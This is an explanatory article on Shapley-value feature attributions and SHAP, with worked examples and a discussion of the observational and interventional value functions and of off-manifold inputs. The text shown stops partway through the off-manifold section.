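# Shapley-value feature attributions: do they explain a model's predictions or divide up credit for them?

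## What does a Shapley-value attribution compute?

A Shapley-value attribution is a set of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that add up to the difference between one of the model's predictions and its average prediction. The numbers come from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperation among a group. Most users encounter them through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

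A trained model is a function f that takes the values of several features, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. If x is the list of one applicant's values, f(x) is the model's prediction for that applicant. The baseline is the average prediction over all applicants, which is the natural guess for an applicant we know nothing about. If the model returns 0.9 for one applicant and the baseline is 0.7, an attribution method splits the gap of 0.2 among the features, for example by giving +0.25 to income, −0.10 to age and +0.05 to everything else. A negative number means that, according to the method, the feature's value lowered the prediction.

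### Dividing a group's earnings

Shapley's original problem was how to divide a group's earnings among its players when each player's usefulness depends on who else is there. A function v gives the amount that the whole group could earn together and the amount that each smaller coalition could earn without the others.

Shapley's method divides a group's earnings by adding the members one at a time, paying each the resulting rise in earnings, and averaging these payments over every possible order. Suppose Ana would earn 60 alone, Ben would earn 20 alone, and together they earn 100. If Ana comes first, she receives 60 and Ben 40; if Ben comes first, he receives 20 and Ana 80. The averages are 70 for Ana and 30 for Ben, which add up to 100. Paying each person what they could earn alone would leave 20 undistributed, while paying each what the pair would lose without that person would give Ana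 80 and Ben 40, which is 20 too much. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value this method gives a player as the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

With n players there are n! possible orders (n! stands for n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the share of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)],

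where the sum runs over all the orders. Many orders place the same players ahead of i and differ only in how they arrange them. If the coalition S comes before i, its members can stand in |S|! different orders, and the n − |S| − 1 players who come after i can stand in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the terms accordingly turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

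where S now runs over every coalition that does not contain i. For three players the weights are 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining either one of the other two, and 1/3 for joining both. The two formulas always give the same answer. The version with orders is easier to picture and to sample from, while the version with coalitions shows which quantities one has to know.

### Turning a model into a game

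Applying the formula to a model means treating the features as the players and the prediction as what they earn. Ben can still earn something without Ana, but the model f can't return a prediction unless every feature has a value. Someone therefore has to choose a value function v(S), a rule for what the model "predicts" when only the features in S are known.

Most Shapley-value attributions use one of two value functions. The observational value function averages the model's predictions over the values that the unknown features take in cases that share the known values. The interventional value function averages them over the values that the unknown features take across the whole population, regardless of the known values. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the two agree only when the features are independent, and say that the value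 function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

Under either rule, v(all features) is the prediction f(x) and v(no features) is the baseline. In Shapley's games an empty group earns zero, whereas a model's baseline is usually some other number. The formula still works because it uses only differences between values of v, so subtracting the baseline from every value doesn't change the attributions. They therefore add up to f(x) minus the baseline, not to f(x) itself.

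### A worked example

Suppose a model f(x) = x₁ × x₂ has two features, each either 0 or 1. It returns 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, like a lender who approves only applicants with both a job and a clean record. Suppose also that each feature is 1 in half of all cases, independently of the other, so the observational and interventional rules give the same result. The prediction to account for is f(1, 1) = 1.

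With neither feature known, four inputs are equally likely and one of them gives 1, so v(none) = 0.25. If we know only that feature 1 is 1, the prediction depends on feature 2, which is 1 half the time, so v(1) = 0.5. Likewise, v(2) = 0.5. With both known, v(both) = 1. The features can become known in two orders.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
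| 2, then 1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Each feature receives 0.375, and the two attributions add up to 1 − 0.25, the prediction minus the baseline. This property is called efficiency, and it holds because in every order the step-by-step changes add up to the full difference between the baseline and the prediction. The weighted sum over coalitions gives the same figures, since with two features both weights are 1/2, and ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.375.

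An attribution belongs to one input, and the same model yields different numbers elsewhere.

| Input | Prediction | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

In the row for (1, 0), feature 2 is 0, so the model returns 0 whatever the value of feature 1, yet feature 1 receives +0.125. This credit comes from the order in which feature 1 is revealed first. Feature 2 is still unknown at that point, so learning that feature 1 equals 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.25 to 0.5.

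Attributions are simpler when a model is a weighted sum of its features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, regardless of the order in which features are added. At x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ⅓, the attributions are +1 and −1. The prediction and the baseline are both 4, so there is no difference to divide, but the features still receive nonzero attributions, which cancel.

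### From Shapley to SHAP

Statisticians applied the formula to models as a whole before anyone used it for single predictions. Some divided a regression's overall goodness of fit among its variables, refitting the regression on every subset of variables to see how much each one added. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko turned to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). They started from a fault in earlier general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Suppose a model returns 1 if either of two features is 1. At the input (1, 1), hiding one feature changes nothing, because the other still guarantees the answer. Both features therefore score zero, even though together they determine the prediction.

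Štrumbelj and Kononenko hid every possible subset of features instead of one feature at a time. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two independent features is 1, each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and both are 1 in the case being explained. The expected prediction is 0.75 before either feature is known, rises to 1 when one is revealed, and stays there when the second is revealed. The first feature revealed therefore gets 0.25 and the second gets 0, so each averages 0.125 over the two possible orders. Hiding one feature at a time gives scores that are too low for this model but too high for x₁ × x₂, where each feature scores 0.5 and the total exceeds the 0.75 gap between the prediction and its expected value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that their scores, which they had defined without Shapley's formula, were the Shapley values of a game in which a coalition of features earns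 the change in the expected prediction when those features are known.

The full calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. Two features make four coalitions, but twenty make more than a million and thirty more than a billion, and each v(S) is an average over many runs of the model. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore replaced the full calculation with sampling. Their procedure draws a random order of the features and a random case from the feature space, then builds two hybrid inputs. Both take the values of x for the features that come before feature i in the order and the random case's values for those that come after. Feature i has its value from x in one hybrid and its value from the random case in the other. The difference between the model's two outputs is one sample, and the mean of many samples approaches φᵢ. On a worst-case assumption about variance, they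 calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature would bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features the model had. In their experiments, about a thousand samples per feature kept the error reasonably low. Even so, on a medical data set with 279 features, explaining a single prediction of one model took over an hour on a laptop of the time.

In a separate 2011 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended the method to regression models, which predict a quantity instead of a class, and their 2014 paper covered both kinds of model. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, built on this work under the name "expectation Shapley values". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP and showed that six existing techniques all approximate a prediction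 by a baseline plus one number per feature. One of the six was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. They then argued that only the Shapley values meet a short list of conditions on such numbers. They define v(S) observationally, but to make the computation practical they let the user assume that the features are independent. Under that assumption, the software fills in unknown features interventionally.

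Lundberg and Lee also contributed a faster estimator, Kernel SHAP, which treats the problem as a regression. It evaluates v for a selection of coalitions and finds the baseline-plus-shares formula that best fits those values. The fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. Every other coalition of size s, out of M features, gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights, and with all coalitions included, the best-fitting shares are the Shapley values.

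For the model x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), the shares must add up to 0.75 and the two one-feature coalitions carry equal weight, so the best fit is again 0.375 each. The fit is not exact for a coalition of one feature, where the formula gives 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625 but v is 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee added shortcuts for particular kinds of model. A later algorithm computes the values efficiently for models made of decision trees (listed in the chronology of the field in Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). Kernel SHAP and sampling usually give the user an estimate of φᵢ, with an error that depends on how many coalitions or orders the software tried.

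### What one may want explained

People who ask for an explanation of a model may want different things. A rejected loan applicant wants to know why the model gave them the score it did. An engineer may want to know how the model behaves across thousands of applicants. A researcher may want to learn about the world the data come from, such as what makes people default on loans.

Shapley-value attributions, as SHAP computes them, address the applicant's question about a single prediction. To describe a model's general behaviour, people often combine many of them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) averaged a feature's attributions over all cases in which it has a given value and plotted the averages as an overview of the model. In the table above, the value x₁ = 1 has an attribution of 0.375 when feature 2 is 1 and 0.125 when it is 0, so its average is 0.25. That average correctly describes the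 model as a whole, although no single case has that attribution. Similarly, Sundararajan and Najmi treat the older division of a regression's goodness of fit as a separate problem, because it measures a feature's importance across all the training data and does not divide up a prediction.

An attribution can describe a model accurately and still be a poor guide to the data. In one of their 2010 experiments, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used artificial data in which the correct label was 1 whenever an odd number of three features were 1. A logistic regression, which can only add up the separate effects of features, failed to learn this rule, and all three features received attributions close to zero. Those attributions describe the model correctly but would be badly wrong as a description of the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko also let flexible models overfit data whose features had no bearing on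 the label, and the attributions showed patterns that existed only in the models. They accepted this because they thought an explanation method should reveal what the model has learned, correct or not.

Two models can also produce different predictions and attributions for the same person. For a woman travelling third class on the Titanic, a simple probabilistic classifier predicted a 67% chance of survival, against 32% for passengers overall, and her sex was the only feature with a positive attribution. A neural network predicted a lower chance, because travelling third class had a much larger negative attribution. The passenger was the same in both cases, so these differences come entirely from the models.

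Attributions describe the model, so using them to support a claim about the world takes further evidence. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee stacked the attributions for many people from a census data set, where a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor, which they took as a hint that many respondents had reported a couple's joint income. They may well have been right, but the attributions showed only that the model relied on marital status. Testing their hypothesis would take evidence about how people had filled in the survey.

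Even for a single prediction, where the method's claim to explain is strongest, its proponents describe it both as explaining and as dividing credit. Lundberg and Lee open their 2017 paper with the importance of understanding "why a model makes a certain prediction". Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe dividing a change among the features in a way that is fair to their contributions, and Sundararajan and Najmi want to "apportion blame" for the difference between prediction and baseline. More recent surveys separate the two ideas more clearly. Sarpong and Commey define attribution narrowly, as decomposing one prediction into contributions, and treat explanation as a broader category that also includes examples, rules and counterfactuals (how the output would change if the input were different). Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*,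 class attributions as one family of explanations among several and describe the numbers as "quantitative responsibility scores".

A feature's fair share of the credit for a prediction is different from the reason for the prediction, as the small example shows. At (1, 1), changing either feature to 0 lowers the prediction from 1 to 0, yet each feature's attribution is 0.375. That figure is the average of the feature's contributions over the two orders in which the features could be added. The model never computes this average, and it receives both features at once. Someone who knows the attributions knows how the formula divides the 0.75 by which this prediction exceeds the baseline, but may still not know why the model returned 1.

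## Should an unknown feature be filled in by conditioning or by intervention?

Suppose an analyst treats an applicant's age, 22, as known and her income as unknown. The observational value function averages the model's predictions over the incomes of other 22-year-olds, while the interventional one averages them over the incomes of all applicants, most of whom are older and earn more. Either average could be described as "what the model predicts for someone aged 22", but the two will usually differ.

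### The two definitions and their names

Let x_S be the values of the features in coalition S for the case at hand, and let X_R be the remaining features, which vary from case to case. E[ ] stands for an average, and a vertical bar means "among the cases in which". The two value functions are:

- Observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

They differ only in the condition after the bar, which limits the observational average to cases that share the known values.

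The interventional rule takes the values of all the unknown features together from one real case, which removes their dependence on the known features but keeps their dependence on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi show why keeping the dependence among unknown features matters, using the model x₁ × x₂ with two features that are always equal and are both 1 in half of all cases. Averaging over whole cases gives a baseline of 0.5. Drawing each feature separately gives 0.25, so the attributions at (1, 1) would have to add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

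The names are confusing. Many authors write "conditional" for observational and "marginal" for interventional, and some take one name from each pair. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, contrast "interventional" with "conditional" values and put the other two names in a footnote. "Marginal" here is the statistical term for the distribution of a variable ignoring the others. Economists also use "marginal" for what one more player adds to a coalition, and in that sense both kinds of attribution are averages of marginal contributions. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses "marginal importance" for how much a feature improves predictions on its own, and "conditional importance" for how much it adds once all the other features are in use.

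The term "interventional" can also mislead. It refers only to entering a different number into the model, but it suggests a change in the world, such as giving the applicant a raise. The causal value function accounts for how a raise would alter her other features, which requires a causal graph.

### A copied feature

For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ returns its first input and ignores its second. Feature 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and feature 2 is an unreliable copy that matches it in 90% of cases. At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the features.

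| At (1, 1) | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(1) | 1 | 1 |
| v(2) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The two columns differ at v(2). When the copy is 1, the original is 1 nine times out of ten, so the observational average is 0.9. The interventional average sets the copy to 1 and draws the original from all cases, where it is 1 half the time, so this average is 0.5. Feature 2's observational attribution is then ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.2, and feature 1's is ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3. Feature 2 gets two fifths of the credit even though the model never uses it.

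At (1, 0), where the copy is wrong, the model still returns 1. The interventional attributions stay at 0.5 and 0. The observational ones become 0.7 and −0.2, because the expected prediction given only the copy is 0.1. The observational attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists. Dropping feature 2 from the list doesn't change the model, but it raises feature 1's attribution at (1, 1) from 0.3 to 0.5.

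Correlation has the same effect in any linear model. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the observational attributions for f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. Feature 1 receives

β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

The first term is the attribution under the interventional rule. The second moves credit between the features, so the first feature still receives ρβ₂x₁/2 when its weight in the model, β₁, is zero. After rescaling to fit the formula, the copied feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the original, and the formula again gives 0.2.

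### Inputs as causes of the output

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that an answer like 0.3 and 0.2 is a mistake. In its example, the two features always have the same value, and the feature the model doesn't use receives 0.25, half of the gap.

Their argument depends on the difference between observing a value and setting it. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings rain, but pushing the needle down by hand tells you nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a "do" operator to express this difference. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to be x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when someone sets X to x.

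Janzing and his co-authors apply this to the program that computes the prediction. They separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone types into the program. In normal use these coincide, but a user could type in an age of 40 for an applicant aged 22. Whatever causes what in the applicant's life, the typed-in numbers cause the program's output, and typing in a different age doesn't change the number in the income field. The inputs that nobody has set therefore keep their usual joint distribution, and the average output when the inputs in S are set to x_S is

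E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)],

which is the interventional value function. The derivation needs no knowledge of how age and income are related in the world. It needs only the fact that the program computes its output from its inputs.

This reversed the usual view of the SHAP software, that the interventional average was only a substitute for the observational one Lundberg and Lee had defined. Janzing and colleagues argued that the interventional average was the right quantity, and that researchers trying to bring SHAP closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition were making it worse. Practice has moved some way toward their view. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used implementations use the interventional function by default.

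Their numerical tests add less than the argument does. They used linear models and took a feature's correct attribution to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional attributions came closer to this standard than observational ones on simulated data with three and with ten features, and on smartphone motion-sensor data. But this standard is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so observational values could match it only by being equal to the interventional ones. The tests therefore show how much the two definitions differ on correlated data, but not which is correct.

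The causal argument is sound if v(S) is supposed to measure how the inputs in S affect the output. It doesn't apply if v(S) is meant to be a forecast of the output by someone who has seen only the features in S.

### Unread features and the single baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion without causal language. They require that a feature receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Shapley's corresponding axiom applies to v instead. In the copied example, feature 2 isn't a null player of the observational game, because v(2) differs from v(none). The attributions are therefore consistent with Shapley's theorem even though they credit a feature that the model ignores.

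This happens readily with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its coefficients to zero, to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Observational attributions still gave credit to the other seven features, whose coefficients were zero.

They also found a practical problem with computing the observational average directly from data. If no other patient in the data has exactly the same blood pressure, revealing it leaves only that patient's own case to average, so the average equals the patient's own prediction. When every value is unique in this way, whichever feature comes first in the order is credited with the whole gap, so all features end up with equal shares, however the model uses them. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would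 be enough to cause this. Counting nearby values as matches reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how close a value must be to count as a match.

One of their complaints is weaker. They report that observational attributions for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of the attributions for each. In their example, one model is y² and the other is x. For a rare case with x = y = 5, the feature y receives 22.5 from the first model, nothing from the second, and 13.25 from the two combined. The mismatch comes from listing only one feature for each separate model and two for the combination, so this is another case of attributions that change with the list of features. With both features listed throughout, y receives 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25.

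Sundararajan and Najmi propose to do without a distribution. Their Baseline Shapley compares the case x with one chosen reference case x′ and fills in every unknown feature from it:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).

In the copied-feature example, with (0, 0) as the reference, feature 1 receives 1 and feature 2 receives 0. The total is 1 instead of 0.5 because the model's prediction is now compared with a reference prediction of 0. A feature the model doesn't read always receives 0. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that, once the reference is fixed, this is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms stated for the model itself.

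Someone still has to choose the reference, and that can be an advantage. For a rejected loan applicant, one can pick a reference case of the same age, so that age receives no credit and the whole difference in prediction is attributed to things the applicant could change. When no single reference stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over references drawn from the data, which gives the interventional value function again.

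Changing the reference group can change the main reason given for a decision, even when the applicant's record and the model stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who has a recent serious delinquency and has used 53% of her available revolving credit. When she is compared with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, the delinquency contributes most to her worse score. When she is compared with passing applicants whose payment histories are more like hers, and who use 27% of their revolving credit on average, her revolving credit use contributes most.

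### The case for conditioning

Both camps introduce v(S) as the prediction when only the features in S are known. Taken literally, this favours conditioning. Someone who knows that the copied feature is 1, and knows how reliable the copy is, should expect the model to return 0.9, and would have to ignore some of that knowledge to expect 0.5. Olsen and colleagues define v(S) observationally, as the average prediction given the known features, and note that this average is also the guess that minimises the expected squared error. Conditioning also uses only combinations of values that actually occur, whereas the interventional rule can pair a 15-year-old with a driving licence.

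Olsen and colleagues describe sampling unknown features at random from the training data as biased whenever features are dependent, while Janzing and his co-authors recommend the same procedure as correct. Neither side has miscalculated. Olsen and colleagues judge the procedure as an estimate of the conditional expectation, whereas Janzing and his co-authors use it to estimate the interventional one.

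*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) responds to the complaint about unused features. It argues that most trained models make some use of every available feature, so a rule that gives unused features exactly zero credit protects against a case that rarely arises outside contrived examples. This may be fair for neural networks, but it fails for models that select their features, such as the diabetes lasso with its seven zero coefficients. The complaint also applies to features the model barely uses. In Rozenfeld's formula, credit moves between correlated features whatever their coefficients, so a feature with a tiny effect on the output can get a large share.

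Conditioning also takes a lot of computation, because each coalition requires its own estimate of how the unknown features depend on the known ones. Olsen and colleagues compared six families of estimators. Methods that assume a particular form for the data's distribution were the most accurate when that form was nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, as with most real data, they recommend either generative models or regressions similar in form to the model under study. The attribution therefore depends on a second fitted model as well as the model under study.

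Even so, people have built tools to compute observational values, such as the software package *shapr* (2025) for R and Python. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the observational version standard in the field and leaves the interventional one aside. That description fits researchers better than most users, who get the defaults in widely used software.

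The observational choice is most clearly useful for finding out what information a feature carries. A hospital deciding which of two correlated tests to keep wants to know how well each would stand in for the other, regardless of which one the current model uses. But *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can receive positive Shapley credit even when it adds nothing once all the others are known. The copied feature, for example, gets its entire 0.2 from the order in which it is revealed first. An analyst who wants to discard redundant features should look at what each one adds when it is revealed last, which is zero for the copy.

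The observational function measures information about the model's output, but a lender wants information about default. Sudjianto and Burakov give conditions under which the two agree. The model's probabilities must be the true ones, the unknown features must follow their conditional distribution, and the averaging must be done on probabilities. The last condition matters because credit models often work in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. If the log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, their average is 2, but the log odds of the average probability are only 1.05.

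*cc-Shapley* (2026) raises a different worry, that conditioning can create associations that don't otherwise exist. Suppose a disease and recent exercise both raise a blood marker, and exercise is unrelated to the disease. If a patient has a high marker, knowing that they exercised makes the disease less likely, because exercise may account for the reading. Exercise therefore receives a negative attribution, even though people who exercise are just as likely to be ill as people who don't. This information helps a doctor interpret the marker, but it can mislead a researcher looking for things connected with the disease.

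### True to the model or true to the data?

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which both of SHAP's inventors co-wrote, argues that neither value function is right in general. It describes interventional attributions as "true to the model" and observational ones as "true to the data", and argues that the choice between them should depend on the application.

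Chen and colleagues first showed the contrast on a health survey of 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body mass index. Interventional attributions gave body mass index no importance. Observational attributions gave it some importance when it was included among the features to be explained, and the importance of the other features fell. Chen and colleagues suggest this could be useful when a lender removes a protected characteristic from a model. The remaining features may still carry information about that characteristic, and an observational attribution to it would be a warning sign. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could also reveal the problem.

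In the first case study, the team trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, once with each value function. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one by one, starting with the top-ranked, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. They concluded that an applicant who wants to know what to change should get interventional attributions.

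The result was almost inevitable. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, so replacing a feature with its average lowers them by exactly the coefficient times the feature's distance from the average, which is the interventional attribution. Chen and colleagues give much the same explanation. The study does show that observational rankings direct people to features that don't affect the score when changed, which is a real drawback. It is weaker as a guide for applicants, who can't set the model's inputs directly and whose features tend to change together.

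In the second case study, the team used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a lasso on the data and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. A random ranking would include about 4 of the 40 in its first 100 places. Both value functions gave rankings that were better than chance, but the observational ranking contained more of the true genes up to each position in the list than the interventional one.

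When two genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and it may keep the wrong one. The interventional rule then gives the true gene no credit, while the observational rule gives it some because it is correlated with the gene in the model. When the lasso has kept the right gene, the observational rule can also credit an irrelevant one, as it does with the copied feature. The observational rule could therefore have done worse overall, but in this experiment crediting the true genes helped more than crediting irrelevant ones hurt.

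Changing the model instead of the value function worked about as well. The team replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to spread its weights over correlated features, and used interventional attributions. This also found more of the true genes than the lasso with interventional attributions. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation had taken six hours on a laptop. The second case study therefore supports spreading credit over correlated genes when the goal is to find candidates to test, but it doesn't show that changing the value function is the best way to do this.

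The choice of rule can change the attributions a lot. In a simulation in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), the features together explain 0.88 of the variation in the outcome. The interventional rule attributes 0.11 of this to the gene feature and 0.66 to a feature correlated with it, while the observational rule attributes 0.25 and 0.50. The paper favors a third version, which assumes an order among the features and raises the gene feature's part to 0.48.

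### Does "it depends on the question" settle the dispute?

The question being asked sometimes determines which rule to use. "Does the lender's model use my postcode?" calls for the interventional rule, at least if a feature that the model never reads must get zero. "Would someone who saw only my postcode have expected this score?" calls for the observational form of v(S). *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats a SHAP value as a statistic, a number that summarises a function, a distribution and a data point. On this view, neither rule gives the one true attribution, just as neither the mean nor the median is the one true statistic. It is more useful for a study to state which choices lie behind its attributions, as Sarpong and Commey advise in their reporting checklist.

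The law sometimes settles the question too. Regulation B, a US rule on credit decisions, requires a lender's reasons for a refusal to relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender couldn't cite the copied feature, so observational attributions are a risky basis for refusal letters.

"True to the data" is less clear than "true to the model" because it covers several questions: what a feature reveals about the model's output, what it reveals about the actual outcome, and what produces that outcome. The observational function directly answers only the first, though it extends to the second when the model's probabilities are accurate. The gene study was about the third, and Chen and colleagues could check the answer only because they had made up the drug response themselves. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*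 (2026) makes the general point that a model may predict well, and an explanation may describe it correctly, even if the model doesn't work the way the phenomenon does.

Naming the application isn't always enough to choose a value function either. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that doesn't use a certain feature, as fairness requires. An observational attribution might lead an auditor to believe wrongly that it does. Chen and colleagues welcome the same kind of attribution as a sign of hidden bias. Suppose feature 2 in the copied example records membership of a protected group and feature 1 is a postcode. The attribution of 0.2 is a false alarm if the auditor wants to know whether the model uses group membership, but a correct warning if she wants to know whether its scores differ between groups. Both are questions about fairness, so she has to decide which one she is asking before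 she can choose a value function.

Rozenfeld rejects this compromise. He observes that, with two features, the observational attributions equal the average of what a causal version of the method gives under the two possible causal directions. In the copied example, if feature 1 causes feature 2, the causal version gives 0.5 to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. If feature 2 causes feature 1, it gives them 0.1 and 0.4. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, the same as the observational attributions. He concludes that conditioning implicitly assumes causal relationships that nobody has evidence for, and calls the approach "fundamentally unsound".

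Rozenfeld's arithmetic is right, but his conclusion goes too far. A Shapley value for two features is always an average over two orders, and each of his causal stories corresponds to one order, so the match was inevitable. A forecaster who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 on seeing the copy relies on a correlation and needs no view about causes. Rozenfeld's objection does hold against anyone who reads the 0.2 as feature 2's effect on the prediction. His deeper reason, given in his conclusions, is that explainability is ultimately about causality. If he is right, an observational attribution can measure information correctly and still not explain the prediction. The disagreement is about which question is a request for an explanation, so answering "It depends on the question" doesn't resolve it.

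Chen and colleagues hoped that the choice might eventually disappear. The two value functions agree when features are independent, so one could first rewrite the features as independent ones. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) does this and computes importance for the rewritten features. But there can be more than one way to rewrite them. In the copied example, one can keep feature 1 and describe the copy by whether it is in error, which is independent of feature 1. At (1, 1), feature 1 then receives 0.5 and the error receives 0. One can also keep feature 2 and recover feature 1 from it and the error, which is independent of feature 2 as well. Feature 2 then receives 0.45 and the error receives 0.05. Both descriptions fit the data exactly, so one still has to choose, now between descriptions instead of value functions.

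Conditioning and intervention disagree most when one feature is an exact copy of another. Consider the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. If the two features are always equal, all three models make the same prediction for every real person, and the observational attributions at (1, 1) are 0.25 and 0.25 for each model. The interventional attributions are 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. They correctly reflect that the models compute different things, but finding the difference requires running the models on (1, 0), an input that never occurs.

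## What happens when the model is run on inputs that could not occur?

The interventional value function runs the model on inputs like (1, 0) because it combines values from two different cases. If it combines one applicant's age of 22 with the rest of a 60-year-old's record, the model scores a 22-year-old with forty years of work experience. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) give logically impossible examples in *Variable importance without impossible data*, such as a person who graduated before they were born, or a resident of Idaho whose home county is Los Angeles. Researchers call such inputs off-manifold, because the combinations that do occur often form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all conceivable ones.

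Almost all of the calculation uses hybrids, which are inputs that combine feature values from the case being explained with values from other cases. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, and all but two require hybrids. The empty coalition uses whole real cases, and the full one uses only the case being explained. Hybrids do no harm when the features are independent, because every combination could then occur. When the features depend strongly on each other, many hybrids lie far from any training case. Training reduces a model's errors on the training cases, so it doesn't directly limit what the model returns elsewhere.

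### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose feature 2 always equals feature 1, and both are 1 in half of all cases. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) can occur. Compare two models:

- f = x₁
- k = x₁ + 4x₁(1 − x₂)

The extra term in k is zero at both possible inputs, so both models return 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and they fit any real data equally well. They differ only at (1, 0), where f returns 1 and k returns 5.

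| At (1, 1) | f, interventional | k, interventional | f or k, observational |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(1) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| v(2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution of feature 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Attribution of feature 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |

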